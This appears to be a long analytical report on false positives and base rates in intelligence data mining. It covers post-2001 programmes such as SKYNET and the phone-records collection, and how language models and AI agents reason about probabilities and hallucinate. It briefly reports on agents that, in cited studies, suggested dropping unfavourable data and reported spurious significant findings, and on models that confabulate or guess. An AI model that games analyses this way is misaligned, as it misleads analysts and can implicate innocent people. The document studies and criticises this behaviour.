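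These experiments mostly used multiple-choice questions, which have only a few wrong answers. Free text allows more wrong answers, so two models may disagree about an invented dinner in Vienna more often than these figures suggest. But reviewing free text also produces false positives. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), only 25% of the errors that models reported in their own output were real, and 28% of those they reported in another model's output.

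A second check is better if it uses different evidence. A border record with a date of birth can separate the two Melniks, no matter who reads it, because the record does not depend on the mistake in the merged file.

### What many searches do

A question about only two people can also produce a false hit if the system runs enough searches. Suppose Melnik and Keller never met, and each search has a 0.1% chance of turning up a misleading coincidence, such as another Melnik's phone near Keller's hotel. The chance that 1,000 independent searches all find no such coincidence is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of finding at least one is about 63%.

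If each of n independent searches has a chance q of misleading, the chance that at least one misleads is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 0.1%, that chance is about 1% for ten searches, about 10% for a hundred, and over 99% for 5,000.

An agent's searches are rarely independent, since each one builds on the last. On average, 1,000 searches still produce one coincidence, but the coincidences tend to cluster. An agent that follows the wrong Melnik will find his phone, his car and his cousin, all apparently near Keller. The analyst may well take these for three pieces of corroboration, though they all depend on the same mistaken identification.

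*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) shows that intuition fails badly when a system looks for many things at once. If a system compares each person with 1,000 suspicious attributes, such as places visited or payments made, and an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one, the chance of matching 15 attributes chosen in advance is around 1 in 10³⁵. But in a city of a million innocent people, a system that flags anyone who matches *any* 15 of the 1,000 will flag about 226. This is because the average innocent person matches five attributes by chance, and in a large city some will match 15 or more.

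The result depends heavily on how much data the agency holds on a person. If closer surveillance of one neighbourhood raises the average number of chance matches per resident from five to ten, the same calculation gives each innocent resident about an 8% chance of being flagged, up from 0.02%. The system could treat every record identically and still flag innocent people in that neighbourhood at hundreds of times the rate elsewhere.

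Pollanen links this to a long argument among forensic statisticians about DNA databases. Some hold that searching a million profiles weakens the evidence of a match, because a bigger search has more chances of a coincidence. Others reply that the likelihood ratio of the match is the same however the police found the person. Pollanen answers that the size of the search hardly matters with DNA, because chance matches are so rare, but that with loose behavioural attributes they soon outnumber the real ones. An archive of calls, locations and purchases looks much more like the behavioural case.

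### Agents that search until they find something

Analysts have always been able to keep searching until something turned up, but this took days, and they knew how many searches had failed. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026), a paper on agents that help companies analyse product trials, observes that analyst time no longer limits such searching. Some users asked an agent to find any seven-day period with a significant result. In a number of sessions, the agent itself suggested dropping readings from unfavourable days.

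*Inference after coding agents* (2026) measured the effect on data with nothing to find. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time, so an honest analysis of such data should report a false discovery about one time in twenty. The experimenters told agents that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding", but also asked them to explain their choices and discuss how exploratory the finding was. The agents still reported a significant result in nearly every analysis.

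An analyst who asks an agent to "find the connection between Melnik and Keller" is giving a similar instruction. "Is there any record that they met, and what did you search?" is better because the answer can be no. This wording is probably not enough by itself, since asking for an explanation helped little in the experiment.

Choosing one analysis from many can mislead even a careful reader, because each analysis can look sound by itself. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents assigned different personas reached different conclusions from the same data, yet human and AI reviewers judged that the analyses had no major errors of method.

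According to the same paper, agents also make this easier to audit, because someone can run the alternatives and see whether the reported result is typical. *Inference after coding agents* used repeated runs, or "replays", to correct the reported results, and false discoveries fell back to between 4% and 6%. An agency could adapt the idea by asking the agent whether pairs of people known never to have met did meet, using the same wording and number of searches as in the real query. If the agent reports a meeting for 30 pairs in 100, its report of a meeting between Melnik and Keller is weak evidence that they met.

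An answer should at least come with a count of the searches behind it. If an agency runs 1,000 searches and wants no more than a 5% chance of a misleading coincidence among them, each search can produce one at most about once in 20,000 times. A matching passport number might meet that standard, but a similar name near the same hotel won't.

### How people handle base rates

People make systematic mistakes with these sums. In 1973 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave participants short personality sketches, supposedly drawn from a set of 100 professionals. They told one group that the set contained 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other group the reverse. When asked how likely each person described was to be an engineer, the first group's estimates averaged 50% and the second's 55%. If 50% was right for the first group, Bayes' rule gives about 84% for the second. Participants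 used the base rate correctly when they had no sketch, so they understood it but stopped using it once they had a description.

Casscells and colleagues (1978) asked 60 students and doctors at Harvard Medical School's teaching hospitals a medical version of the question. If one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test wrongly comes back positive for 5% of healthy people, what is the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease? The answer is about 2%, assuming the test catches every real case. Only 11 of the 60 gave that answer, while 27 said 95%.

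*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes physicians who still mistake a test's detection rate for the chance that a patient with a positive result is ill. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* found some degree of base-rate neglect in many surgeons' answers to clinical scenarios. In one scenario, a scan detects 85% of wrist fractures but also wrongly shows a fracture in 25% of healthy wrists. If 5% of such patients have a fracture, a positive scan raises the chance only to about 15%. It would be unwise to assume that intelligence analysts are better at this than surgeons, though they may be.

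People solve more of these problems when percentages are replaced with *natural frequencies*, which are counts of people. In the Harvard problem, 1 person in 1,000 is ill and tests positive, and about 50 healthy people also test positive, so 1 positive result in 51 is real. When the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage (1995) presented 15 problems this way, the share of correct solutions rose from 16% to 46%, which still left most answers wrong. A 2018 paper by Weber, Binder and Krauss, cited in *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases* (2025), reports that only 24% of people succeed with natural frequencies. A system should therefore do the calculation itself and print "about 1 in 100 of these hits is likely to be real" next to the list.

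### How language models handle base rates

Older results conflict. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models of the GPT-4 generation ten classic questions about beliefs, including one on base rates, 100 times each. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten questions, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight, and Llama 3 70B to five. However, famous puzzles are a poor test because their solutions may be in a model's training data.

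Current models do well on new problems if they have time to reason. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed models a list of past cases with known outcomes and asked for the probability of the outcome in a new case. The models also had to choose an action, given the penalty for each kind of mistake. When the cases had no other features, only the base rate mattered. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no consequential mistakes on these problems, or on those with one feature. Errors appeared as the number of features rose to three and five. With its reasoning turned off, GPT-5.5 often chose badly even on the simplest tasks. When given the probability, it still picked the matching action only 87% to 90% of the time. If an agency turns off reasoning to save money or time, the model may lose the ability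 to judge probabilities and act on them.

Training can also make a model give base rates too much weight. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six families of openly available models whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and told them how common AI texts were. The models gave this base rate too little weight before they were trained as assistants, and most gave it too much afterward. A model that overweights base rates would miss real members of the network, because it would dismiss good evidence against anyone from a mostly innocent population.

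The most useful of these experiments for intelligence work is probably the one in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026). A model had to judge which of two urns, with different mixes of red and blue chips, someone was drawing from. It had the starting odds and its own observation of one chip. Another participant reported the colour of a second chip, and the model had to decide how far to trust that report. The experimenters tested ten configurations, including versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, and told the models to use Bayes' rule. Nine combined the numbers almost perfectly.

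The models differed greatly over how reliable the source was. The reports were true 80% of the time, though the models didn't know this. One GPT-5.6 model treated most reporters as completely reliable and nearly all the rest as worthless, while Claude Opus 5 rated them about 90% reliable on average. A report that is right 80% of the time can multiply the odds by at most 4, and one that is right 90% of the time by at most 9. A perfect report has no such limit. Two models could therefore read the same informant's account, make no arithmetic errors and still disagree completely about Melnik.

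Irrelevant details about the reporter also mattered. Another GPT-5.6 model, at its high reasoning setting, disregarded the report in 46% of sessions when the prompt described the reporter as Black and in 9% when it described the reporter as white. Warning the smaller GPT-5.6 model that reports were not always accurate made it reject far more of them, when it should have trusted each a little less. Showing the model, round after round, whether earlier reports had been true did work. An agency can do something similar if it has a record of whether an informant's past reports were true.

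A model can also reach false certainty by assigning zero probability to an innocent explanation. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old, about a doctor and a nurse, one of whom had performed surgery. In at least 99% of trials, the models put the chance of a nurse performing surgery at exactly zero. With that chance at zero, the base rate no longer affects the answer. The same would happen if a model assumed that only a smuggler would meet Keller four times, when Keller's dentist might too.

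All the tests that required a calculation supplied the figures or the data needed to work them out. An analyst who asks "Is Melnik a courier?" supplies neither the number of couriers nor the system's error rates, and the archive may not contain them. The better current models can do the calculation, so the agency should include its best estimate of each figure in the question, with a range.

### When false hits are tolerable

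Defenders of large searches reply that a hit is only a lead. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who criticizes data mining to find terrorists, accepts this for some uses. In *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror*, he gives the example of card companies, where a false positive means one phone call for the customer. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* makes a similar case for calling back before a large bank transfer, and adds that checking only high-value decisions can also raise the base rate.

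The arithmetic partly supports the defenders. Narrowing 10 million people to 10,100, including 99 of the 100 smugglers, is useful even though 99% of the hits are innocent. Base rates alone cannot establish that the NSA's surveillance was "useless for finding terrorists", a conclusion by Floyd Rudmin, a professor in Norway, that Schneier (2006) endorsed in *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy*. The usefulness of a search also depends on how well the next check works and what it costs. The record of programmes that governments actually ran is better evidence than any invented example.

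If an analyst can clear a hit in ten minutes from records the agency already holds, 10,100 hits take about 1,680 hours, or roughly one person's working year. Many agencies would gladly spend that time to find 99 smugglers. At an hour per hit, they would need six people for a year. Long lists of false hits also tire analysts, who then start to dismiss real hits too.

The next check must also be able to clear an innocent person. A date of birth will clear the wrong Melnik in minutes. The dentist is harder to clear, because the agency may have to look into his private life to learn why he keeps meeting Keller. A defence of data mining on the website of the EFF, an American digital rights group, concedes that nearly all hits will be false when real cases are rare, but argues that data about relationships may later help to show that a person was wrongly flagged. That is plausible for a man whose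 associates are all plainly harmless, but less so for someone who really does know the suspect.

A check that takes the agency little effort may still harm the person being checked. An analyst can read someone's messages in a few minutes, but doing so invades the privacy of everyone in the conversation. If the agency questions, searches or detains the people on a list where 1 hit in 100 is real, it does this to 99 innocent people for each smuggler. The defence holds for a desk check that uses records the agency already lawfully holds and can separate the innocent from the guilty. It fails where a vague suspicion can be enough for detention, as Israeli sources described in the West Bank.

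It also fails if the hit stays in the file after an analyst has cleared the person, because the next search may return it as if it were new evidence. The agency has to delete the hit or record the clearance where every later search will find it.

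## What data mining for terrorists found after 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American and European agencies searched very large collections of records for terrorists. Courts and watchdogs later published some of the results, which show how often the leads produced nothing useful.

### Starting from a suspect or from a pattern

A *suspect-based search* starts from a known person, phone number or address and follows links to others. A *pattern-based search* starts from a description of how terrorists might behave and looks through everyone's records for people who fit it. The earlier question about Melnik and Keller is suspect-based, and the one about couriers in a city is pattern-based.

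Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, argued that agencies should focus on searches that start from a suspect. Jeff Jonas was a chief scientist at IBM, and Jim Harper worked for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Their main evidence was the case of two September 11 hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar. American intelligence had connected both men with al-Qaeda by early 2000, but the FBI began to look for them only in late August 2001. It gave the search for al-Mihdhar to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, and allowed 30 days to open a case.

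Al-Hazmi and al-Mihdhar both had California driving licences in their real names, and al-Hazmi was in the San Diego phone book. The hijackers also shared flats, postal addresses and credit cards, so anyone who found these two could have followed the links to several others. Jonas and Harper think a private investigator with access to commercial databases might have located them easily.

This argument relies on hindsight, as they partly concede, because they knew which two names mattered. The FBI had other leads in August 2001, and nobody has said how many of those had equally good links to al-Qaeda and led nowhere. But the story shows that the agencies already held the decisive records and had not acted on them.

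### The case against pattern-based searches

Jonas and Harper gave two reasons why pattern-based searches would fail. The first was a lack of examples. Card companies can teach software to recognise fraud because they see many thousands of frauds a year. Major terrorist attacks happened once or twice every few years, and each was planned differently, so software had little to learn from. An agency could look for unusual behaviour instead, but most unusual people are harmless, and a terrorist can try to act normally.

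The second reason is the low base rate. Even a 1% false positive rate would flag three million innocent Americans, and investigators would have to take time away from better leads to deal with them.

Just after the attacks, Hank Asher, who owned the data company Seisint, searched American records for people with characteristics, including ethnicity and religion, that he thought might suggest ties to terrorists. An early search returned 32,000 people, and Asher eventually produced a list of the 1,200 he considered most dangerous. Five of them were hijackers who had died in the attacks. Jonas and Harper point out that more than 99% of the list was wrong even though Asher already knew who the attackers were and how they had operated.

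The same figures can also support the case that the list was useful. About 1 person in 240 on the list was a hijacker, compared with about 1 in 16 million in the whole country. At a day's work per name, checking all 1,200 would have taken one investigator five or six years, or a team of 20 a few months. Any agency would have done that work to find five hijackers before the attack. In a second-hand quotation in Abbott Analytics (2010), an unnamed NSA data miner made this argument in general terms, saying that the agency would probably be wrong 99% of the time but that this was far better than guessing.

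Asher already knew who the attackers were when he tested his search, so his list can't show how many of the next group of attackers the same search would have found, and it could easily have found none.

### The replies

Kim Taipale, who ran a research centre on technology and security policy, answered Jonas and Harper before a Senate committee in January 2007. In *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, Taipale (2007) accepted that a single search of the whole population would produce mostly false positives, but said that no sensible agency would work this way. It would start with a group that has a higher base rate, apply a test that takes little effort, and use more demanding or intrusive tests only on those who remained. It could then follow links from confirmed cases to find people the first test had missed.

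Taipale suggested, for example, screening all frequent-flyer accounts for ones that several people share, then screening those for any connection with a suspected terrorist, such as a phone number. This might well have worked in 2001, when one hijacker booked his ticket with another's frequent-flyer number. But the second step requires a known suspect, so most of the method's power comes from suspect-based searching, which Jonas and Harper already supported.

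Taipale proposed to get around the lack of examples by looking for the crimes and preparations that come before an attack, such as identity theft, money transfers and buying weapons. Some of these are common enough for software to learn to recognize. But nearly all identity thieves have no connection with terrorism, and an agency would still have few examples of those who do. The signs also aren't independent of one another. A recent immigrant may send money abroad, share a flat and change phones often, all because he is poor.

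Taipale argued more convincingly that screening in stages could work, but admitted that it needed more research on real systems. Taipale also wanted agencies to use the results only to decide whom to investigate further.

A committee of the National Research Council, which advised the US government on science, took a position between these two. Its report, *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), called automated identification of terrorists "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal", referring to software that looks for anything unusual and treats it as a possible plot. The committee thought analysts could usefully search for patterns known from earlier attacks, or for the few practical ways of attacking a particular target. It argued that even if such searches only forced terrorists to try new methods, this would put them at a disadvantage.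 But it said nobody should be arrested, searched or denied a right because of a data mining result alone.

The National Research Council committee also worried about false links. It found no accuracy measure that agencies used systematically when they merged files from databases with no shared identifier.

The Noisy Channel's *NRC Report Data Mining Won't Find the Terrorists* (2008) objected that any such technique yields false positives and should be judged by whether it does better than the alternatives. That is the right test, but the published results of actual programmes allow only a partial comparison.

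### Tips from the President's Surveillance Program

In January 2007, senators wanted to know whether data mining had prevented any attacks. Harper (2007), in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, replied that secrecy made it difficult to tell even which programmes used data mining. Two years later, the inspectors general (internal watchdogs) of the Department of Justice, the Department of Defense, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2009) gave a partial answer for the largest programme. The government released a censored version of their report in 2015.

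From October 2001, President Bush allowed the NSA to collect international calls and emails inside the United States without a court order. The agency also collected bulk *metadata*, the records of who contacted whom and when. Its analysts started from a suspect's number and listed the numbers in contact with it, a method called contact chaining. They sent the results to the FBI and CIA as tips. The searches were mainly suspect-based, though they drew on the records of millions of people who were not suspects.

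The FBI twice studied how many tips were significant, meaning that they led to the identification of a terrorist, the deportation of a suspected one, or the recruitment of an informant. The first study sampled tips from October 2001 to December 2005 and found that 1.2% were significant. The second reviewed all tips of a particular kind from August 2004 to January 2006 and found none that were. Censors removed the total number of tips from both studies, so readers cannot calculate how many tips the 1.2% represents.

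If each lead took an agent a day, the FBI would have spent about four working months on every useful one at a rate of one in 83, which is not hopeless. But agents complained to the inspectors general that the tips gave too little detail about the foreigners involved, and field office managers said the system did not rank the tips by importance, so agents had no good way of choosing where to start.

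Robert Mueller, then the FBI's director, defended the programme by saying that the bureau had to follow every lead. He "would not dismiss the potency of a program based on the percentage of ...", and the FBI's leadership concluded that it was of value. A low percentage does not prove failure if one of the hits stops an attack, but officials struggled to name such a hit. They tended to cite the same few cases, which the censors also removed.

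Neither the CIA nor the NSA kept a systematic count of what the tips had achieved. CIA officers told the inspectors general that they used the tips together with other intelligence, which made it hard to credit a success to any one source. That difficulty is real, but it doesn't explain why nobody recorded which tips had turned out to be wrong.

Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA when the programme began, claimed a different benefit. He said it had helped to establish that the United States had fewer terrorist cells than officials had feared. A search that finds nothing can be reassuring only if it would probably have found a cell that was there. Nobody had measured the programme's detection rate, so its failure to find more cells was weak evidence that there were few.

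### Phone records in bulk, and after

From 2006, a court allowed the NSA to continue collecting American phone records in bulk, but analysts could search them only from a number they had reasonable grounds to suspect was connected to terrorism. According to AlterNet's *NSA Collected Data on Millions of Americans Just to Investigate 248 People* (2014), they used fewer than 300 such numbers in 2012 and 423 in 2013. However, in January 2009 the court learned that the NSA had been running automatic daily searches from an alert list that included numbers nobody had checked against the reasonable-grounds standard.

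The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent American agency, published the most thorough review in January 2014. Its members had access to classified briefings but could not find a single case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group. He had not been planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

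Two of the board's five members opposed ending the programme. They argued that counting foiled plots was too narrow a test, because the records could also show that a foreign plot had no American connection, which would let investigators work elsewhere. The majority did not think this justified keeping the whole country's call records.

Congress replaced the programme in 2015. Phone companies then kept the records and, under a court order, gave the NSA those within two steps of a suspect's number, meaning the records of its contacts and their contacts. If each phone is in contact with 1,000 others, two steps reach about a million. PCLOB reported in 2020 that 14 orders in 2018 produced 434 million records covering more than 19 million phone numbers. The record count includes duplicates, and some of the numbers belonged to businesses that make marketing calls. Still, each order averaged about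 1.4 million numbers. A search that starts from a suspect can therefore cover much the same people as a search of everyone's records.

The new programme cost over $100 million in three years, according to PCLOB, and had recurring data errors. Companies had sent records that the NSA had no right to receive, and in 2018 the agency began deleting everything it had collected under the law since 2015 because it could not separate those records from the rest. The programme led to 15 intelligence reports, at nearly $7 million per report. PCLOB found that only two gave the FBI information it did not already have. One led to a foreign intelligence investigation. The FBI followed up the other and decided that no further action was needed.

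### Profile searches and passenger screening in Europe

Germany ran the clearest test of a pattern-based search on a whole population. Some of the September 2001 attackers had studied in Hamburg, so the police looked for "sleepers" like them. They searched university, residence and immigration records for Muslim men aged 18 to 40 who were current or former students and came from mainly Muslim countries. In North Rhine-Westphalia alone, the police received about 5.2 million records. The nationwide search produced a file of about 32,000 people for further checks.

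Germany's Federal Constitutional Court noted in an April 2006 judgment that, as far as it knew, the search had not exposed a single sleeper or led to any criminal charge. The judges held that a general fear of attacks was not enough to justify such a search. The search's failure was predictable because the profile was based on a handful of men and fit tens of thousands of ordinary students, and none of its criteria related to planning an attack.

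Airline passenger screening in the European Union combines both kinds of search. Computers compare bookings with lists of wanted people and with patterns, such as unusual routes, that police associate with serious crime. In 2019, according to European Commission figures, the computers flagged 0.59% of passengers. Officials reviewed these matches and passed on those for 0.11% of all passengers to other authorities. Out of every million passengers, the computers flagged about 5,900, and officials rejected about 4,800 of them.

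Some of these false hits are cases of mistaken identity, which occur because bookings often contain a name but no date of birth. The human check removes many of them with little effort. However, the figures don't track cases after they are referred to the authorities, so they don't show how many led to convictions. They also cover many kinds of serious crime, so they cannot show how well the system finds terrorists.

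### Better results from reading chosen targets' messages

PCLOB reached a much more favourable conclusion in July 2014 about collection under Section 702, a law that lets the NSA obtain the calls and emails of particular foreigners abroad. The programme had about 89,000 targets in 2013, and more than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism contained information from it. The board reviewed about 50 cases in which officials said the programme had helped. In about 30 of them, it had provided the first clue to an unknown plot or terrorist.

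In 2009, the NSA was monitoring an email address that an al-Qaeda contact in Pakistan used. Najibullah Zazi, who was preparing to bomb the New York subway, wrote to it from the United States for urgent advice on making explosives. His message was far stronger evidence than a phone record, which would have shown only that somebody in Colorado had contacted somebody in Pakistan, as thousands of people do.

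This success is an imperfect guide because officials chose the cases they gave the board, and there is no matching count of targets who turned out to have nothing to do with terrorism. The collection also picks up messages from innocent people who write to a target. Even so, the contrast with the phone records is large and supports Jonas and Harper's advice to start with people investigators already have specific information about.

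| Programme | What agencies searched | Hits | Useful results | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President's Surveillance Program | International messages and bulk metadata | Tips to the FBI and CIA; totals secret | 1.2% of sampled leads; none in the second study | Agents' time on leads that mostly had no link to terrorism |
| Bulk phone records to 2013 | American call records, from 423 starting numbers in 2013 | Tips to the FBI | One unknown suspect; no plot | Storage of the country's call records |
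| Successor, 2016–2018 | 434 million records in 2018, from 14 orders | 15 reports in all | Two gave the FBI something new | Over $100 million |
| German profile search | 5.2 million records in one state alone | About 32,000 people | No sleeper found; no charges | Police checks on innocent students |
| EU passenger screening, 2019 | Airline bookings | 0.59% of passengers | 0.11% referred to authorities | Manual review of every hit |
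| Section 702 | Messages of about 89,000 targets in 2013 | Over a quarter of NSA terrorism reports used them | First clue in about 30 reviewed cases | Collection of innocent people's messages |

### SKYNET

The best-known pattern-based search is SKYNET, an NSA project that looked for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistani phone records. In 2015, The Intercept published slides about it leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The slides date from 2012 and describe work in progress.

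The NSA had metadata on about 55 million Pakistani mobile phones. It used this to calculate some 80 features for each phone, describing its owner's travel, contacts and daily routine. These included trips between particular cities, frequent changes of handset or SIM card, and receiving calls but seldom making any. A machine learning program called a random forest then combined many simple yes-or-no rules about these features into a score for how closely each phone's use resembled a courier's.

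The NSA had seven examples of real couriers. It mixed their phones with 100,000 randomly chosen ones, whose users it treated as innocent. It then trained the program on six of the couriers and tested whether it could find the seventh. When analysts set the threshold so that the program missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of the other phones. After they added phones mentioned in the NSA's own intelligence reports to the training data, the false positive rate fell to 0.008%.

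Across 55 million phones, the 0.18% rate comes to 99,000 phones and the 0.008% rate to 4,400. If Pakistan had 100 such couriers and the program found 50, about 1 hit in 2,000 would be real at the higher rate and about 1 in 90 at the lower one.

The detection rate is even less certain than this suggests, because a system that finds three or four couriers out of seven could have a true rate anywhere between roughly 10% and 90%. Patrick Ball, a statistician who works on human rights cases, told Ars Technica in 2016 that there were too few known cases to train and test such a model properly. Holding one courier back for each test avoids testing the program on examples it learned from. But all seven had already come to the NSA's attention, perhaps because they worked together or were careless in the same way, and a courier from another network might look quite different.

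The analysts were encouraged that many of the highest-scoring phones were ones the NSA was already monitoring. This shows that the program's scores matched earlier suspicions. If some of those suspicions were mistaken, the program would have learned to repeat them.

One of the highest-scoring phones probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Zaidan travelled to interview militants, and he had interviewed Osama bin Laden. The slides described him as a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. A reporter who covers al-Qaeda and a courier who works for it can leave very similar phone records.

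Nothing in the slides shows that a SKYNET score led directly to a drone strike, so they do not support Ars Technica's suggestion that the program might have contributed to the killing of thousands of innocent people in such strikes. An agency hunting for al-Qaeda's leaders also has good reason to follow a courier and keep him alive. The scores may have served only as leads for analysts. In that case, a list of 4,400 phones could have been useful if the analysts had a reliable way to clear people like Zaidan. There is no public evidence of what they did with the list.

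### What a model that reads content could change

The German search failed mainly because terrorists are so rare, and SKYNET would have failed for the same reason if anyone had acted on its scores alone. A language model doesn't change that rarity, but it can supply stronger evidence, because it can read what people wrote as well as record whom they contacted. This raises the likelihood ratio used earlier to estimate false hits. A model that read Zaidan's messages would probably have found arrangements for interviews, and one that read Zazi's would have found the request about explosives.

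The benefit is largest when the agency already has lawful access to the messages of a few hundred people it has reason to suspect. Reading the messages of 55 million people would still be a pattern-based search. It would flag novelists, people making jokes and people discussing the news, and it would intrude much more on people's privacy than collecting their phone records.

A language model could also have made the FBI's tips more useful. The National Research Council noted that most data specifically about terrorists was free text, video or audio, which the data mining software of the time handled badly. A model can now search that material and explain why a foreign phone number matters, an explanation the agents said was missing. But if the archive holds nothing more about the number, the model may confabulate a reason, turning a vague tip into a convincing but false one.

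Poor data caused other failures, and a language model would help with these only sometimes. It may detect that a merged file gives two dates of birth, or that a phone number within two steps of a suspect belongs to a call centre. But it cannot supply a date of birth that a booking never included, and it could not have identified which phone records the companies had sent the NSA by mistake.

The shortage of known cases is harder to overcome. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about terrorism, so it may recognise a plot without being shown thousands of examples. Agencies would still need cases with known answers to measure how often it is wrong. The National Research Council suggested planting invented terrorists, or the records of real ones such as the September 2001 hijackers, in a large database to see whether a system found them. Old cases are now a poor test, because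 a model's training data almost certainly includes accounts of al-Mihdhar and al-Hazmi, and it may recognise their names. Testers would have to change the names, dates and places, and the model might still recognise the story.

Technical limits do little to explain why the follow-up counts are missing. Mueller told the inspectors general that it is very hard to judge a programme without "tagging" its leads to see what part they played in each investigation. An agency could have done this in 2001 by numbering every tip and requiring whoever closed it to record the outcome, including whether the person was innocent.

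## Checking whether the records support an answer

A language model's explanation of why a phone number matters helps an investigator only if the records in the archive support it. An analyst can find most confabulations by comparing each statement with the record it cites, but this is slow, and some records already contain errors. Measured error rates range from under 1% to more than 70%, depending on the model, how much text it has to read, and what the testers count as an error.

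### Errors in the text before the model reads it

Whisper, a widely used speech recognition program from OpenAI, sometimes writes sentences that nobody spoke. Koenecke and colleagues measured this in 2024 on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on the language disorder aphasia. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) recounts their finding that about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. Of these made-up passages, 38% were harmful, for instance because they added violence or false associations. They were more common in transcripts of speakers who paused for longer.

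Invented text is a worse problem in recordings without any speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that one version of Whisper wrote text for 40.3% of such clips. Much of it consisted of subtitle phrases, fillers and repeated acknowledgements. A phone tap will contain many similar stretches because it picks up long silences, traffic and televisions. A stray subtitle phrase is easy to spot, but an invented "yes" after "Will you be at the station at six?" makes the transcript show an agreement to meet that isn't in the recording.

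Partial remedies exist. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) lists the phrases that Whisper hallucinates most often so that software can remove them, but the software could also remove a phrase that a speaker really said. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) describes a modified version that produces text from non-speech audio over 80% less often and transcribes real speech as well as before. If the same reduction applied to the 40% figure, about 8 in 100 speechless clips would still produce text.

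If a transcript contains an invented sentence and a language model quotes it, an analyst who checks the quotation against the transcript will find that it matches. The analyst can catch the error only by checking the recording.

Translation adds errors, especially when the source is a spoken dialect. *AlexandriaX 2026* (2026), which describes a competition in translating varieties of Arabic, reports uneven progress across them. *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (2026) compares 16 language models on 16 dialects and still describes the problem as hard, partly because speech can vary a lot between regions of one country. The test sentences come from MADAR, a collection of mostly travel phrases, which are probably easier to translate than a heated, informal phone call with poor audio.

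Some translation errors concern what a speaker means by a phrase in context. An Arabic speaker who ends a sentence with "God willing" may be making a firm promise or politely avoiding one, and the English translation can make either sound definite. If a sentence could lead to action against someone, a linguist who knows the dialect should listen to the original recording first.

### Why a model guesses instead of abstaining

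*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the problem comes from how developers train and test models. In the first stage of training, a model learns the patterns in a huge body of text. Birthdays don't follow patterns the way spelling does, so a model can't work out a birthday it has rarely or never seen. Kalai and colleagues derived an approximate lower limit on the resulting errors. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

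That limit does not apply to a finished product, because developers can train a model to say that it doesn't know. They have had little reason to do so, since guessing scores better than abstaining on most standard tests. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none.

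They proposed telling the model a confidence threshold, t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model that has a probability p of being right then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

if it answers, which is more than zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that is 80% sure would lose one point on average by answering, so it should abstain.

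Current models differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) asks factual questions that models must answer from memory. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got the most answers right, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that about 22% were wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and its figures imply about 59% right and 5% wrong. Of the questions that Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, did not get right, it answered 4% wrongly and abstained or answered in part on the rest.

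The more cautious pattern is usually better for searching an archive, because an analyst who gets no answer can still look elsewhere but may stop looking after a wrong one. These scores aren't enough to decide which model to buy, though, since a model that guesses about chemistry from memory may not guess when it is given documents.

Guessing from memory is also much less likely to produce a correct answer about an archive, because a model's training data includes Einstein's birthday many times but probably contains nothing about Melnik.

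### How searches and questions lead to false answers

Retrieval can miss the record that answers a question or return a similar one. If an analyst asks about a shipment in May, the search may find the contract for an April shipment with the same sender, goods and port. The model then reports the April details and cites a real record.

*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested a small research agent meant for personal devices. The agent cited only about 40% of the sources it should have, because the search had not found the rest. When it could read 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400, more of its citations supported their claims, but it still could not cite sources the search had missed. In any system that shows the model only snippets, the sentence that withdraws an allegation may come just after the part the model sees.

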